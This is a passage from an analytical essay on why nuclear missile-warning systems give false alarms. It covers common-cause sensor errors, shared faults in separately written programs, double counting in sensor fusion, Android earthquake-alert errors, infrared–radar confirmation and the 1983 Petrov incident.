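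Agreement among sensors can therefore raise the probability of an event above one half only if the common cause is rarer than the event. This requirement is hard to meet when the event is very rare. A system that makes one check a minute takes just under two years to make a million checks. In the example, a common cause that occurred more than once in that time, on average, would keep the probability below one half, however many sensors agreed.

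The limit applies to readings that the common cause can produce. If that cause triggers sensors but rarely produces what looks like a missile track across several scans, q is smaller for a full track than for a simple detection, and the limit is higher. Adding a sensor that the common cause does not affect also raises the limit. When three sensors agree, agreement from a fourth of the same kind raises the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent, whereas agreement from a fourth that has the same error rate but is unaffected by the common cause raises it to about 50 per cent.

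A similar limit applies to a single test that a computer repeats. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, examine a test for prime numbers used in cryptography. A number that is not prime passes each round with a probability of at most one in four, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of accepting it to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could flip one bit of the program and make it accept such numbers every time. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of this at about one in four trillion for a program that has been in memory for a month. More rounds cannot reduce the error rate below that figure, which is over 2⁸⁰ times the intended rate.

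### When more agreement lowers confidence

Gunn and colleagues also show that, beyond a certain point, further unanimous evidence can make a conclusion *less* probable. One of their examples is a police line-up in which many witnesses all pick out the same suspect.

The error rates come from experiments with staged crimes. In a fair line-up of six people, a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. The model assumes that 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the police steer the witnesses. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. Before any witness speaks, the probability of guilt is set at 50 per cent.

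With these figures, one identification raises the probability of guilt to about 79 per cent, and three unanimous identifications raise it to about 94 per cent, the highest it can reach. With five unanimous witnesses it falls to 88 per cent, and with ten it falls to 59 per cent. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence of guilt than three.

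The fall happens because honest witnesses are unreliable. Even when the suspect is guilty, ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all identify him only about once in 700 times, compared with about one time in three at a biased line-up. Bias therefore explains a long unanimous run much better than a fair line-up does, and identifications from a biased line-up give no information about guilt.

The table does not show this effect because its sensors never miss a real event. If each sensor instead detects a real event nine times in ten, with independent misses, and the common cause still triggers all of them, the probability of a real event peaks at about 0.7 per cent when three sensors alarm. It falls to 0.35 per cent with ten and 0.12 per cent with twenty, because a real event would set off all twenty only one time in eight.

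The result depends on the assumptions that a line-up is either fair or heavily biased and that bias affects every witness. It also requires that bias is equally common for guilty and innocent suspects, that identifications from a biased line-up do not distinguish between them, and that the witnesses are otherwise independent. Gunn and colleagues relax two of these assumptions in a parallel example about laboratory tests of a Roman pot, where contaminated clay corresponds to the biased line-up. If 80 per cent of contaminated pots come from Britain, a long run of positive tests leaves an 80 per cent probability of British origin instead of 50 per cent. If the test still works on contaminated pots, but poorly, confidence falls for a while and then rises towards certainty as results accumulate.

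Gunn and colleagues conclude that a decision rule based on a threshold may need an upper limit as well as a lower one. They cite a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all of them voted to convict. But a fixed upper limit would be dangerous in missile warning, because a large real attack might trigger every working sensor and the software would then dismiss it. It would be safer to treat unusual unanimity as a reason to check for an error the sensors share. That requires knowing how many sensors a real event normally triggers, since unanimity is suspicious only if real events usually fail to trigger some of them.

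### Separately written programs

A common cause can be a programming mistake as well as something physical. When two programs analyse the same radar data and both report a missile, their agreement is weak evidence if both programmers made the same mistake. The best-known evidence on this comes from research on N-version programming, in which several people or teams write programs to one specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voting program takes the majority answer. Its advocates expected separate teams to make different mistakes, so that the majority would nearly always be right.

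Knight and Leveson tested that expectation with a simple anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar reflections and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers used a different set for each to avoid filtering out shared faults. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the output with that of a 28th program they had already tested heavily. Each version produced 241 results per case and failed the case if any of them was wrong.

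Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 127 such cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In more than half of the 1,255 cases, three or more programs failed, enough to outvote the correct answer in some panels of three. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same cases, so being taught in the same place does not fully explain the shared failures.

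Several of the shared mistakes were subtle errors of geometry or arithmetic. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but not with the program's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

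Most of the 241 results were intermediate values, so a program could fail a case and still reach the right launch decision. The 1,255 cases are therefore not a count of false launches. The experiment measures how often programs fail together, which is what matters for independence, but it does not give a false-alarm rate for missile defence.

The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped originate N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' methods casual. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

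Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently. Their critics had not published failure rates for the six programs or tested statistically whether the failures were independent. The student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier published experiments. A NASA-led team had produced 20 programs by a method close to the one Avizienis favoured, and its analysis also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in that study.

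Knight and Leveson had a much stronger case on the narrow question of statistical independence. Their data also show that voting helped considerably, and they did not claim it was useless. Single versions failed about 700 times per million cases on average, while panels of three failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, panels of versions with the same individual failure rates would have failed only about once per million cases. A calculation that assumed independence would therefore have understated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

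The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson said that its results might not extend to others. Later studies, including some of AI-written programs, had similar results. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and counted 429 coincident failures, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026) found that voting among AI-written programs delivered less than half the gain that independent failures would allow.

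Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when a life-critical system requires extremely low failure rates. They also argue that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence. A designer will seldom have enough data to show that two warning programs almost never err together.

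### Double counting in sensor fusion

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict, can make a single error look like agreement. Suppose a radar station sends its estimate of a missile's position to two command centres, which then exchange estimates. Each centre receives the radar's data twice, once directly and once as part of the other centre's estimate. If the software treats these as independent, it counts the same data, with the same measurement errors, as two confirmations.

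The standard formula for combining two independent estimates a and b of one quantity, with variances A and B, is

1/C = 1/A + 1/B

c = C(a/A + b/B)

where c is the combined estimate and C its variance. Suppose a radar puts the range at 100 km with a typical error of 4 km, so that the variance is 16. Combining the estimate with a copy of itself gives a variance of 8, or a typical error of 2.8 km. If the network passes the same estimate round until the software has counted it ten times, the typical error appears to be under 1.3 km, although nobody has taken a new measurement.

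Such false precision can also make the gate described in the previous section reject valid readings. Suppose a second radar, with a typical error of 3 km, reports a range of 110 km. If the estimate has its correct variance of 16, the reading's d² is 4, which is below the limit of 6.63, and the software accepts it. If the variance has shrunk to 1.6 because the estimate was counted ten times, d² is 9.4, and the software rejects the only independent reading it has.

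If every report lists the measurements behind it, software can remove the overlap before combining them. In a large network with many routes for passing on estimates, this is often impractical. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a cautious alternative for cases where nobody knows how far the errors are correlated:

C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C[ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

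Here a and b may have several components, such as range and height. A and B are covariance matrices, which describe the size of the errors in each component and how they vary together. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that makes C smallest by some measure, such as the sum of its variances. Because the two weights add up to one, combining an estimate with its own copy leaves its uncertainty unchanged, so the radar's typical error stays at 4 km however many times the estimate is recombined.

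Covariance intersection still improves on a single sensor when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose two radars view an object from directions at right angles. One has a typical error of 1 km east–west and 4 km north–south, and the other has the reverse. Treating their errors as independent gives a combined error of about 0.97 km in each direction. Covariance intersection, with ω at one half, gives about 1.37 km. This is somewhat worse than each radar's 1 km error in its better direction but far better than its 4 km error in the other, and it does not understate the uncertainty, however the two radars' errors are correlated.

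That guarantee holds only if each input's stated uncertainty is accurate. If a shared fault has moved both estimates 50 km from the truth while each has a stated error of 4 km, covariance intersection will produce an estimate that is also about 50 km off, with a stated error of no more than 4 km. The method keeps repeated information from shrinking the stated error, but it cannot detect an error already present in the inputs.

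The same caution applies to alarms. If an assessor doesn't know how the errors of three sensors are related, the probability that all three give a false alarm could be as high as the probability for any one of them, which is 0.01 in the earlier example. In that case their agreement guarantees a likelihood ratio of only 100, and the event has about one chance in 10,000 of being real, the same as after a single alarm. Most real systems will fall between this worst case and full independence, and an assessor needs to know the possible common causes to claim more than the minimum.

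### Android earthquake alerts

Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones are a hard case because they rely on a huge number of cheap sensors that have much in common. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, report that over three years the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and delivered alerts in 98 countries. Google designed it largely for places without the expensive seismic networks that systems like ShakeAlert depend on.

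Each phone has an accelerometer, the sensor that turns the screen when the user tilts the phone. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how a stationary phone that detects what looks like a P-wave sends a signal and its approximate location to Google's servers. The servers look for an earthquake that would explain the signals from many phones. *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025) reports that they declare one if the fit provides enough confidence.

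Comparing nearby phones works well against errors confined to one phone. If someone bumps a table, the phones next door stay still. The check works less well when something other than an earthquake, such as a storm, shakes phones across a whole town. The number of shaking phones is then weak evidence that the ground moved, and ten thousand may be no better evidence than a hundred.

Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* reports that the system had issued 1,279 alerts by March 2024, of which three were false. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, although the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) had reported that the developers' algorithms could already distinguish earthquakes from the widespread shaking of large thunderstorms.

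Thunder is a common cause that is particularly hard to tell from an earthquake because it spreads outwards from one place, as earthquake waves do. Timmer (2025), in *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*, explains that thunder produced widespread vibration centred on a single location, and that the team responded by improving its model of acoustic events. Speed should help distinguish the two, since sound travels through air at about a third of a kilometre per second and P-waves travel through rock at several kilometres per second. With an explicit model of thunder, the software can test whether thunder or an earthquake fits the data better, instead of testing only whether an earthquake fits well enough.

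The remaining false alert occurred when an unrelated mass notification made many phones vibrate and the system classified the vibration as ground shaking. The Decoder reports a similar problem with the system's own weaker earthquake alerts, whose vibration had interfered with its detection algorithms. This is a form of double counting, because the system's output returns as new sensor data. Google says it has since corrected the problem. An obvious defence would be to exclude signals from phones that have just received a notification, though the system would lose those phones as sensors for a few seconds.

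Three false alerts in 1,279 is a good record, but it depends on how often earthquakes occur across the 98 countries as well as on how well the software rejects storms. In a country with many thunderstorms and few strong earthquakes, a larger share of the same software's alerts would be false.

In February 2025 the system sent a false alert in Brazil, a country of that kind. Around two in the morning, phones across the country warned of an earthquake of magnitude up to 5.5. 9to5Google described it as the system's first wide-scale false alarm. Google does not appear to have published the cause. Sergio Fontes of Brazil's seismographic network suspected that the system was poorly calibrated for the country, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025).

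The network's seismometers had recorded nothing. Fontes pointed out that they can register tremors below magnitude 2, so they would certainly have picked up an earthquake of the reported size. The lack of a seismic recording was stronger evidence than data from any number of additional phones, because the seismometers would have responded to a real earthquake but were not affected by whatever had affected the phones. The comparison came only after the alert had gone out, and many of the countries that Google's system was meant to serve have no such network.

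## Confirmation by a second physical kind of sensor

In Brazil, people compared the phones with seismometers only after the alert had gone out. Missile-warning centres try to make the equivalent comparison before anyone acts. They call this dual phenomenology, which means confirming an event with two types of sensor that rely on different physical effects. The sensors are infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground-based radar, which detects the missile itself. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes a US requirement that two different sources confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch.

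### Why infrared and radar make a good pair

A rocket's exhaust consists mainly of hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at wavelengths near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. Warning satellites measure only narrow bands around these wavelengths. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that cold water vapour and carbon dioxide in the lower atmosphere absorb light in the same bands, so most of the sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud never reaches the satellite. The atmosphere also hides the missile at first, so a US satellite detects it only when it reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 km, about a minute after launch.

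A radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes from solid objects, so it measures position and speed directly. It can follow a missile after the motors have burned out, when satellites no longer have a plume to detect.

The two sensors also give false alerts for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a plume in infrared, but it does not produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. In 1979, the Mount Hebo radar reported a spent rocket body as a missile. The rocket's motor was not burning, so an infrared satellite would not have detected a matching launch.

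Under Bayes' rule, confirmation by a second kind of sensor can greatly raise the probability that an alert is real. In the earlier example with three sensors, a common cause kept that probability at about 1 per cent however many similar sensors agreed. Suppose those sensors are infrared satellites and the common cause is sunlight on clouds. Suppose also that a radar always detects a real missile and falsely reports one on 1 check in 10,000, whether or not sunlight has misled the satellites. If the radar confirms the satellites' report, the probability of an attack rises from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

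That calculation assumes that nothing else, such as a faulty computer that handles both sets of data, affects both sensors.

### How long confirmation takes

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar cannot detect a missile still below the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimated that the Soviet Union in 1983 would have had up to 15 minutes of warning from radar and perhaps 30 with satellites. On a 30-minute flight, radar confirmation would therefore come about 14 minutes after the satellite's first detection. The gap is shorter for the United States, which has radars in Greenland and England, much nearer to the missiles' path.

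Leaders who want to launch their own missiles before the warheads land cannot use all the time that remains. Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, a set of lecture slides on Russian early warning, estimates how long each step would take. Radar crews need about a minute to track the objects and estimate the size of the attack. After a decision, it takes two to four minutes to send and authenticate the order, one to three for missile crews to carry it out, and one for the missiles to get clear of their silos. Combining these estimates with the 15 minutes of radar warning gives the following timeline:

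| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 minute | An infrared satellite detects the plume |
| About 15 minutes | A radar near the target country's border detects the missile |
| About 16 minutes | Radar crews have estimated the size and direction of the attack |
| 22 to 26 minutes | Last chance to order a launch before the warheads land |
| About 30 minutes | The warheads land |

Leaders who wait for radar confirmation have six to ten minutes to confer and decide. Submarine-launched missiles leave much less time. Postol estimates that Russia's radars would give seven or eight minutes' warning of a US Trident missile, which by the same calculation leaves between zero and three minutes.

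A rule that requires both sensors can be satisfied only when the slower one reports. Satellites give officers an extra 14 minutes to wake people and check equipment, but they do not lengthen the time between confirmation and the deadline. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet satellites could provide independent confirmation of an attack, but without radars stationed far forward they could not give leaders more time to decide. A leader who acted on the satellites alone would have more time but no confirmation from a second sensor.

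### Why two infrared satellites are not enough

A single infrared satellite measures the direction of a plume but not its distance, so the missile could be anywhere along a line. A second satellite, viewing from a different angle, gives another line, and the missile is where the two cross. The US military calls this stereo coverage. Hayes notes that Strategic Command's 2011 instruction required 100 per cent stereo coverage of an area before staff could rate theatre warning there as "green". Stereo coverage differs from dual phenomenology because both satellites measure infrared light.

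A second satellite provides stereo coverage, which improves the location estimate, but Forden argued in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008) that eliminating false alarms may be an even more important reason to have one. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. But when the sun, a cloud and a satellite nearly line up, the cloud can act like a mirror and send far more light towards the satellite, an effect called specular reflection. A US satellite image of a rocket launch in November 2006 shows clouds near the Earth's edge made unusually bright in this way, although the image exaggerates the effect by adding together several minutes of light. A satellite in a different direction would be outside the reflected beam.

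Other infrared sources, such as aircraft afterburners and large fires, are visible to warning satellites from every side. A second infrared satellite would confirm the heat without showing that it came from a missile. Both satellites may also send their data to one ground station, where the same software would interpret it. Stereo coverage therefore protects well against mirror-like reflections but much less against hot objects or faulty software.

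Satellite operators also check whether a source of heat moves. The older US Defense Support Program satellites scanned the Earth every ten seconds, and each detector covered a square about 1 km across. A missile usually leaves its square between scans, while most natural sources stay in place. According to Postol, software on the ground then looks for detections whose positions and times fit a moving missile, and compares their path and brightness with those of known missile types.

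Sunlight could pass even this test. Forden imagined a storm front moving across the edge of the Earth's disc while the sun lit one thundercloud after another, making the bright spot appear to travel. He thought newer satellites, which he guessed scan at least once a second, would make such an imitation less likely, but he advised against relying on that when a second satellite was available.

### The Soviet alert of 26 September 1983

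The Soviet false alert of 1983 is the best-known case in which sunlight seems to have been mistaken for missiles, but the evidence for it is thin. Podvig cautions that Soviet documents on such incidents are virtually nonexistent and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Much of what is known about events in the control room comes from interviews with the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov.

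Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Oko ("eye") warning satellites. The Soviet Union had accepted the system into service only in December 1982. The satellites followed long elliptical orbits and took turns watching the US missile fields. Forden and colleagues count nine satellites, while Podvig counts seven in operation that September.

The designers had tried to avoid reflected sunlight by choosing an unusual viewing angle. At the top of its orbit, each satellite viewed the missile fields at the edge of the Earth's disc. A rising missile would soon appear against black space, and light reflected from the ground would have to pass through a lot of absorbing air.

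Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was nearing the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km above northern Europe. It was still daytime at the main US missile field, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom, continued into space, would have pointed at the sun when the alarm sounded. High cloud over the base, above most of the air that was supposed to absorb sunlight, could then have reflected it towards the satellite like a mirror. The shallow viewing angle that normally reduced background light would have made that light much brighter.

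The geometry can be calculated, but the presence of the clouds is inferred, and Forden and colleagues call their explanation a guess. Other evidence fits it fairly well. A high-level Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first time the sun, satellite and missile fields had lined up this way since the system became operational. If so, months of normal operation would not have revealed the problem.

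The computer first reported one launch, then four more over the next few minutes, and the warning rose to the category of "missile attack". According to Forden and colleagues, the later reports came from other clouds as sunlight hit them in turn. The additional reports made the alert look more serious, but if one alignment of sun and satellite caused them all, they added little evidence of an attack.

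The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. That ruled out some hardware faults, but a working system can still misinterpret sunlight. Operators could also examine the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch, so the alert was not perfectly consistent. The picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, so it could not provide dual phenomenology, but it gave people a chance to catch a misinterpretation by the software.

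Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* mentions that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. For roughly the first quarter of an hour, the screens would have been empty even during a real attack, because the missiles would have been below the radars' horizon. Empty screens would have been strong evidence against an attack only after that, but Petrov seems to have made his judgement earlier.

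Podvig's summary of Petrov's account gives three other reasons for the judgement, none of which came from a second sensor. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension that autumn. He also expected any US attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before.

Accounts differ on what Petrov's decision prevented. In the popular version, his report averted a nuclear war. Forden and colleagues thought that the computer's warnings might have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered getting calls from people who wanted more information. In Podvig's more recent account, the first alarm also passed automatically through the whole chain of command, and Petrov then judged it to be false. Alarms had reached the General Staff before, apparently with some regularity.

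Podvig concludes that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". He finds no evidence that senior commanders were preparing to treat the alarm as real. He argues that even if they had been, they would at most have transmitted a preliminary command, which makes a launch technically possible without ordering one. This is a reasonable reading of Soviet procedure, but it is less certain how frightened leaders would have followed it if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

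Accounts also differ on how the army treated Petrov. Forden wrote on Arms Control Wonk that Petrov was court-martialled, but this is probably a mistake. The article Forden wrote with Podvig and Postol mentions only an investigation, which Petrov believed was meant to find a scapegoat. According to press reports collected by the National Security Archive, Petrov's superiors first praised him, then questioned him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in the logbook.

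In 1984, according to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the US missile fields from a very different direction than the existing satellites, so at least one of the two views would always be free of mirror-like reflections. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such events. The backup satellite addressed the suspected cause of the 1983 alert, but it also relied on infrared, so confirmation by a different physical effect still had to come from radar.

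Russia may since have lost the second view. Postol listed four satellites of the newer Tundra type that Russia launched between 2015 and 2020. All were in elliptical orbits, and he thought they still viewed missile fields at the Earth's edge. He believed Russia had at most one geostationary warning satellite left by 2022. His slides also quote three Russian experts who responded to earlier criticism by saying their country could detect a nuclear attack in time to respond.

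### When radar gives no clear answer

If satellites detect missiles and radar does not, the missiles may not exist, or the radar may have been unable to detect them. Suppose satellite reports have raised the probability of an attack to 1 per cent, and the radar detects 95 per cent of the missiles that pass through its field of view. If the missiles would still be below the horizon, the radar is equally likely to detect nothing with or without an attack, so the probability stays at 1 per cent. If they should already have come into view, the probability falls to about 0.05 per cent. If there is also a one-in-four chance that real missiles would take a route outside the radar's coverage, the probability falls only to about 0.3 per cent.

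Gaps in radar coverage can last for years. After the break-up of the Soviet Union, Russia lost a radar in Latvia that would have warned of missiles from the Atlantic. In 2000, Forden and colleagues described a corridor from the Pacific through which submarine-launched missiles could reach Moscow without any radar warning. If Russian radars detected nothing, that was no evidence against an attack through that corridor.

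An attacker might also disable the radar first. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces X-rays that ionise the air at heights of 60 to 80 km, and the ionised air absorbs radar signals. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 km above the Pacific. Postol estimates that for tens of minutes after such an explosion, a warning radar could not have searched the sky behind the blast. Russian radars are particularly vulnerable because they use low frequencies, which their designers chose to get stronger echoes from warheads.

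The sudden loss of a radar is different from a working radar that detects nothing. Radars fail for ordinary reasons, but an attack also makes failure more likely, so losing one just after a satellite alert should raise the estimated probability of an attack. Other sensors can help explain the loss. For example, the United States has satellites that detect nuclear detonations. If they are working and detect no explosion, it is unlikely that a nuclear explosion blacked out the radar, though sabotage or a conventional strike is still possible.

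Cruise missiles and bombers produce much weaker infrared signals than ballistic missiles and do not follow predictable ballistic paths, which Richter and Tom argue makes dual phenomenology difficult to apply to them. Hayes doubts that a system focused on ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones, even after modernisation. Officers who insisted on an infrared detection before believing a radar report of cruise missiles might dismiss a real attack, but accepting radar alone would remove the protection of a second sensor type.

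Even when both types of sensor work perfectly, they can both detect a harmless rocket and reinforce a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radars correctly detected a research rocket from Norway, and an infrared detection of its exhaust would have made the alarm more convincing. Dual phenomenology, the use of two physical kinds of sensor, checks whether a rocket exists but gives much less information about who launched it or why.

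For this reason, the US system also keeps track of planned launches. Strategic Command's instruction sorts US and cooperative launches into three types: launches that sensors will probably detect and that could become reportable events, launches that sensors will probably detect but that could not become reportable, and research rockets, which sensors might detect but are not expected to. These categories help staff recognise a rocket only if someone has told them about it.

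Another country's sensors could also supply confirmation. In the late 1990s the Congressional Budget Office examined a proposal to send Russia filtered data from US warning satellites, which would cost about $5 million over five years. The data could have reassured Russian officers during a false alert, but they might not have trusted it while they feared a US attack. Forden and colleagues also discussed putting video cameras at each country's missile silos. A camera would show directly whether a missile had left its silo, but it would not detect launches from submarines.

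### US, Russian and Chinese practice

The United States has the clearest public record. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction defines "warning coverage" as the system's ability to detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles by dual phenomenology, meaning with two physical kinds of sensor. The coverage rating is based on separate ratings for infrared and radar. A sensor system is rated green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 but less than 75 per cent, and red if it covers less than 25 per cent. At the time, the main warning radars were in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England.

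A green rating can thus leave up to a quarter of the threat area without one of the two sensor types. The definition also covers only what the system can do and sets no rule about what the President must wait for. The difference between a strict requirement and a strong preference for confirmation would matter most if one sensor type reported an attack while the other was unavailable, but in the passages that Hayes quotes, Strategic Command does not explain what officers should do in that case.

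The Soviet Union relied on a different form of confirmation. In Podvig's account, an alarm from the warning system would have led to a conference call between the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could issue the preliminary command, which opened the communication channels needed for a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally from sensors that detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders could still decide not to retaliate.

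Waiting for nuclear explosions is a much stronger check than waiting for radar confirmation, because no reflection or harmless rocket can cause one. It also means that the first warheads land before the country retaliates. Soviet planners thought they could accept this. According to one document that Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country that feared losing nearly all its missiles, or its leaders, would find such a delay harder to accept.

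Current Russian practice is less clear. Since 2020, official doctrine has allowed the use of nuclear weapons on receipt of "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and in 2024 the government extended the wording to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this clearly allows a launch based on warning data alone. But he also suggests that Russia may have written it partly to make an attacker uncertain, and that the basic Soviet procedure may still apply. Russia has not published what makes the data reliable, or whether satellites and radar must agree.

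Postol argues that US firepower and poor Russian satellites have forced Russia into a posture in which it would, under certain conditions, launch automatically. Podvig's evidence suggests that the Soviet system did not work this way. Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but it lacked support among the leadership and never came into operation. Russia may have changed its practice since then, but Postol's argument mainly shows that it has a motive to do so.

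The sensors' limitations also affect how Russian officers should interpret a small alert. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. If one type of sensor did not detect a few reported missiles, that was therefore weaker evidence of a false alert than if it did not detect hundreds.

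China has more recently built both kinds of sensor. The US Defense Department assessed in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to support an "early warning counterstrike", a retaliatory launch before the attacker's first warheads explode. China has the equipment for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom think it probably lacks the corresponding safeguards.

Their evidence comes mostly from what Chinese specialists write. An official textbook from 2020 emphasises rapid response and barely discusses false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that the writers worried mainly about missing real events. Chinese research on false alarms tends to propose technical remedies. One group, for example, combines several scans within a prediction gate, but this does little against a persistent false source.

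Two statements offer some evidence to the contrary, but neither shows that China requires two types of sensor, because a human could still order a launch on the evidence of one. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. In 2024, China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed with President Biden that humans should remain in control of nuclear decisions.

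### When software combines the evidence

Richter and Tom are particularly concerned about sensor fusion. Chinese researchers, including some connected with a missile-test complex in Xinjiang, have proposed software that combines measurements from many sensors into a single verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile. Dual phenomenology requires officers to know which sensor types detected the missile. If they see only the combined verdict, they may be unable to tell whether infrared and radar agreed or one of them supplied nearly all the evidence.

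An officer who sees only the combined likelihood ratio for an alert cannot tell whether the software has overstated the evidence. Suppose the software gives the infrared data a ratio of 1,000 and the radar data a ratio of 100. If their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 100,000. The software could also reach 100,000 from infrared data alone, before any missile had risen high enough for radar to detect it. Now suppose that sunlight produces an equally convincing infrared track on one check in 10,000, and that the software does not allow for this. The infrared data alone then justify a ratio of at most 10,000, so the software has overstated the evidence at least tenfold. The alert with radar support still justifies a ratio of roughly 90,000.

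Combining the data still has advantages. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion can reduce the effect of noise or error in any one sensor, keep the system working if a sensor fails, and speed up detection. It can also use weak evidence, since a faint plume and a faint echo may together indicate a missile even if neither would trigger an alarm alone. By contrast, a rule that requires two separate alarms will catch only 81 per cent of real missiles if each sensor type independently detects 90 per cent.

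Officers can use both methods. Software can fuse data to track a missile and also show separate infrared and radar assessments to the people who must confirm the attack. It can also fuse data within one sensor type, as the US satellite ground station in Colorado does when it combines satellite data into event reports. This is compatible with dual phenomenology as long as the radar assessment stays separate. The danger Richter and Tom describe comes from discarding the separate assessments, or from giving officers so little time that they look only at the combined one.

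Richter and Tom say that research on fusion does not prove that China lacks a dual-phenomenology requirement, and that secrecy makes it hard to judge with high confidence. They would be more likely to believe that China has one if fused results played only an advisory role, if separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or if Chinese leaders discussed false alarms more openly. They find few such signs in Chinese journals.

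That absence is modest evidence at best, because China would probably keep its actual rules for confirming an attack secret whether they were strict or lax. Journal articles show what researchers are trying to build. They make it plausible that Chinese officers will receive fused verdicts, but give much less reason to think they will receive nothing else.

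## Checking that the data are live and intact

Comparing infrared with radar helps only if both sets of data came from the sensors and reached the officers unaltered. On 9 November 1979, test data entered the live warning system, and NORAD's screens showed a massive missile attack that no sensor had detected. In June 1980, a faulty chip altered messages NORAD was sending to other command posts.

The test data of 1979 arrived intact, but they were not live. This is a problem of provenance, the record of where data came from, whether they are live, and what people or software have done to them. The messages of June 1980 were live but had a separate problem with message integrity, because they did not arrive exactly as their sender composed them.

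### Why realistic data prove little

An officer cannot tell live data from a test scenario by how convincing the attack looks, because the people who write test scenarios deliberately make the sensors' reports agree. A scenario without the noise and gaps found in real data might look suspiciously tidy, but a careful designer adds them.

Bayes' rule shows why a consistent display does not establish that an attack is real. Suppose that on any one check the probability of a real attack is one in a million, and the probability of a test scenario leaking into the live system is one in 100,000. If both would produce the same display, the odds that the attack is real are one to ten, or a probability of about 9 per cent. More missiles on the display, with more detailed tracks, would not change the odds, because a test scenario can produce them as readily as a real attack.

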